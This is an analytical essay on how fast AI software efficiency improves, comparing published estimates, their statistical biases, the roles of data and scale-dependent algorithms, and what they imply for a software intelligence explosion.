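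Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the method in 2025 to models from the preceding two years. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average. Scher's overall guess, as Epoch AI reports it, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. These figures describe how soon developers can catch up to a level that someone has already reached. These developers know the level is attainable and can train on the stronger model's outputs. A developer at the frontier has neither advantage, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast software advances the frontier.

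The other method is to fit a formula relating performance to compute and time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, did this for 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly older designs such as the LSTM. It took the Chinchilla formula for the loss and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow exponentially with the calendar year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an Epoch AI study of about a hundred image-recognition models, had similarly found that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months.

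Ho and colleagues used the slope within Llama families to estimate how much of each model's score came from compute, and attributed the rest to software. They then tracked that remainder over time among leading models. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, but the Llama 2 slope gives fourfold and the Llama 3.1 slope 20-fold. A lower slope, k, attributes less of the observed improvement to compute and more to software. It also converts each unit of improvement into a larger saving in compute, so small errors in k have large effects.

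Whitfill and colleagues rearranged their equation for the growth of METR's time horizon, g_Y = γ·(g_C + g_A), to get

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

With a slope of γ = 0.454, the data give g_A = 1.27, or a 3.5-fold software gain a year. This result is sensitive to the pace of recent progress. With compute growing fivefold a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months implies a 2.7-fold annual software gain, and one that doubles every four months implies about 20-fold. The 20-fold figure would include any gains from longer reasoning, and it relies on a γ measured in models without reasoning training.

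The table shows what each estimate implies for the IQ trend if training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range | Trend overstates compute by | IQ points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | 1.6 | 3.9 to 5.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | 1.8 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.1 | 3.1 to 4.1 |
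| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Scher, catch-up only | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |

The range of 4.5 to 6 IQ points assumes software improves only twofold a year, slower than every central estimate in the table. With Ho's best guess for software progress, the IQ trend is about 3 points per doubling. But the software estimates come from language-modelling loss and general benchmarks, and software progress may have been faster or slower on visual puzzles described in words.

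Ho's figure is a judgment rather than a calculation. It includes post-training, and there is very little public data on how much compute that uses. One supporting case is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the knowledge test MMLU. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models gives a software gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Agreement among estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they describe different things. The first two concern training efficiency and are both misleading, according to the essay. The third concerns the cost of running models, which fell mostly because developers distilled their best models into smaller ones.

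### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

More data would not necessarily fix the statistical estimates. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good software in any given year, so no company could be ahead of another. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the result. In a simplified version that ignores model size and the irreducible part of the loss,

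ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

Here L is the loss, D the amount of training text, t the year, and ε how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. β measures how much the loss falls as the amount of text grows, and β_year measures how much it falls each year with the amount of text fixed. The rate of software progress is β_year/β, the yearly growth in text that would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

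Nobody can observe ε, so a regression attributes its effect to whatever is correlated with it. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of software progress is too low. The errors reverse if companies with better methods use less text, which might happen because they need less to stay ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of software progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

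Experiments with a fixed recipe suggest that the error makes software progress look too fast. They give a β of about 0.37, compared with the 2024 paper's estimate of about 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, the paper overstated the growth rate about ninefold. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, an efficiency gain of only 12% a year.

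Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. A gain of 12% a year would also be hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b's large lead over GPT-3, even if part of that lead comes from training on test-like questions.

Ho and colleagues' later method avoids some of this bias because models with the same recipe have the same ε, but it estimates k from only twelve Llama models.

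### Software gains that grow with compute

Most of these estimates apply the same software multiplier to small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The revised paper puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 7.9-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 29-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, up from 6.3 and 26 in the earlier version.

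The researchers also removed newer components of the transformer, such as its activation functions and its way of encoding word positions, to measure each one's contribution. Most gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped, so the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but the actual total at small scale was 7.9. A modern transformer and one stripped back to the style of 2017 improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew. The newer components therefore shift the line of capability against compute without making it steeper, whereas the switch from the LSTM to the transformer did make it steeper.

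The transformer's advantage grew 3.7-fold while compute grew thirtyfold, so each doubling of compute raised the advantage by about 30%. This can be written as A = A₀·C^m, with m ≈ 0.38. Putting it into the general formula gives

S = a + k·ln A₀ + k·(1 + m)·ln C

where k is the LSTM's slope. The additional gain, k·m·ln C, could count as either hardware or software. Compared with an LSTM, it is software progress, because an LSTM would need ever more compute to keep up. Within a family of transformers, it is part of the return to compute, because the recipe stays the same and only C changes. A forecaster who takes the slope from a transformer family and then adds software progress measured against an LSTM counts the same gain twice.

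The rate of software progress therefore depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token uses only part of the network. Only training compute grows from one model to the next. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so software progress is zero by that comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the paper's conclusion in similar terms: people chose an old algorithm as their reference and mistook the growing advantage of a single newer one for a steady flow of inventions.

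Even the gain from one fixed algorithm to another can be measured in two ways. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one from the compute the new one saves in matching the old. The two measures agree if the algorithms' scaling lines are parallel, but they differ widely for the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM would need 29 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If both lines are straight, a transformer could match an LSTM trained on that same budget with about one-eleventh of the compute.

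Extended to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023, the results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the move from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute between model size and text to the Chinchilla split together account for 88% of that gain. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used a single multiplier for all scales, had attributed about a fifth of the total to the transformer, but noted that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

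For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better software could be as low as 20-fold. Moore's law alone would improve hardware 32-fold over ten years, so at that scale hardware may have improved faster than software.

The large totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level for which the paper calculates the gains, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would become a large one. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The part attributed to the Chinchilla split assumes that developers had been following the older rule, but whether they had is unknown for many models. The experiments still give good reason to doubt that software progress would continue at its past rate without larger training runs,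 but they do not establish how much it would slow.

### The role of better data

The experiments with LSTMs left out changes in training text, which may matter more than changes in the models. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold software gain every year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want their models to do well.

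Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They could not compare losses across different texts, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

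At 10^19 FLOP, better training text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models were worth 3.7-fold. The product of these gains is 44-fold, but the newest model recipe trained on the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe trained on the oldest text. That is 1.57-fold a year, far below the usual estimates. Part of the gap may come from the small scale of the experiments and the choice of benchmarks. Different text would help on a programming test, for instance.

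Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so each poor document harms them more. A large model can tolerate messy text, and strict filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Newer model designs may have helped mostly by keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment cannot measure.

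Better data also depends partly on hardware, because large models write or filter some of it. Filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far, and most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 probably used less training compute, yet its capability score was 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A trend of score against compute fitted to these two models alone would slope downward, as if extra compute made models worse.

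At k = 0.168, a gain of 0.56 units is equivalent to 4.8 doublings of compute, or a 28-fold increase. The increase is about 16-fold with the Llama 2 slope and about 106-fold with the Llama 3.1 slope. These figures are lower bounds on the software gain because they are calculated as if the two models used equal compute.

Growing returns to scale cannot explain this 28-fold gain, because the scale did not grow. Training in reasoning explains much of it, since it improved the first reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would have. That leaves a gain of nearly threefold in less than six months, which better data could plausibly explain. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, so part of what looks like software progress here comes from inference compute.

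The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is a poor guide to the usual pace of progress, because developers can introduce reasoning training only once. But a forecaster who knew only GPT-5's training compute would have predicted that it would be worse than GPT-4.5.

### Whether software could improve without more hardware

If software can improve quickly on a fixed amount of compute, slower hardware growth matters much less. The extreme possibility is a software intelligence explosion, also called a software-only singularity. In models of this process, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

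Many estimates of r assume that software has improved threefold a year. For a given amount of research, r is proportional to the logarithm of that rate, so using Ho's tenfold instead would roughly double r and make an explosion look much more likely. Ho also gives a reason to lower the estimates, because the gains they attribute to research include some that appeared only because training runs grew. Those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

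This reply is weaker for a developer that already has a lot of compute. A developer able to train with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP throughout the 2010s would have gained the transformer's full several-hundredfold advantage at that scale in one jump when it adopted the architecture, with little gain before or after. Past growth rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often AI researchers could find another improvement of that size.

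Finding such improvements may take growing amounts of compute. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small trials but failed in large ones. Other ideas can work only at scale, so a researcher without enough compute might discard them. One commenter on the forum version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributed algorithmic progress to compute and expected it to stop soon after compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues likewise assume in their forecasts that experimental compute is the only driver of software progress.

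Better data might be a way around the bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating.

Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment that Patel and Han report, points out that automated researchers could test many improvements to training text by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Small tests need little compute. Patel and Han's main grid of 49 combinations used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a three-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. But their doubts about large models apply here too. If the best text for a small model is not the best for a large one, researchers who rely on small tests will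 often pick the wrong text, and they will need large training runs to find out which text is best.

Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of five tenfold software gains in one year at about 15%. Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after AI systems take over AI research was six such gains. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic supports Greenblatt's view that AI labour can speed up software progress. But Anthropic's total computing power was growing quickly at the time, so nobody has yet seen how much AI systems can improve software with a fixed supply of computing power.
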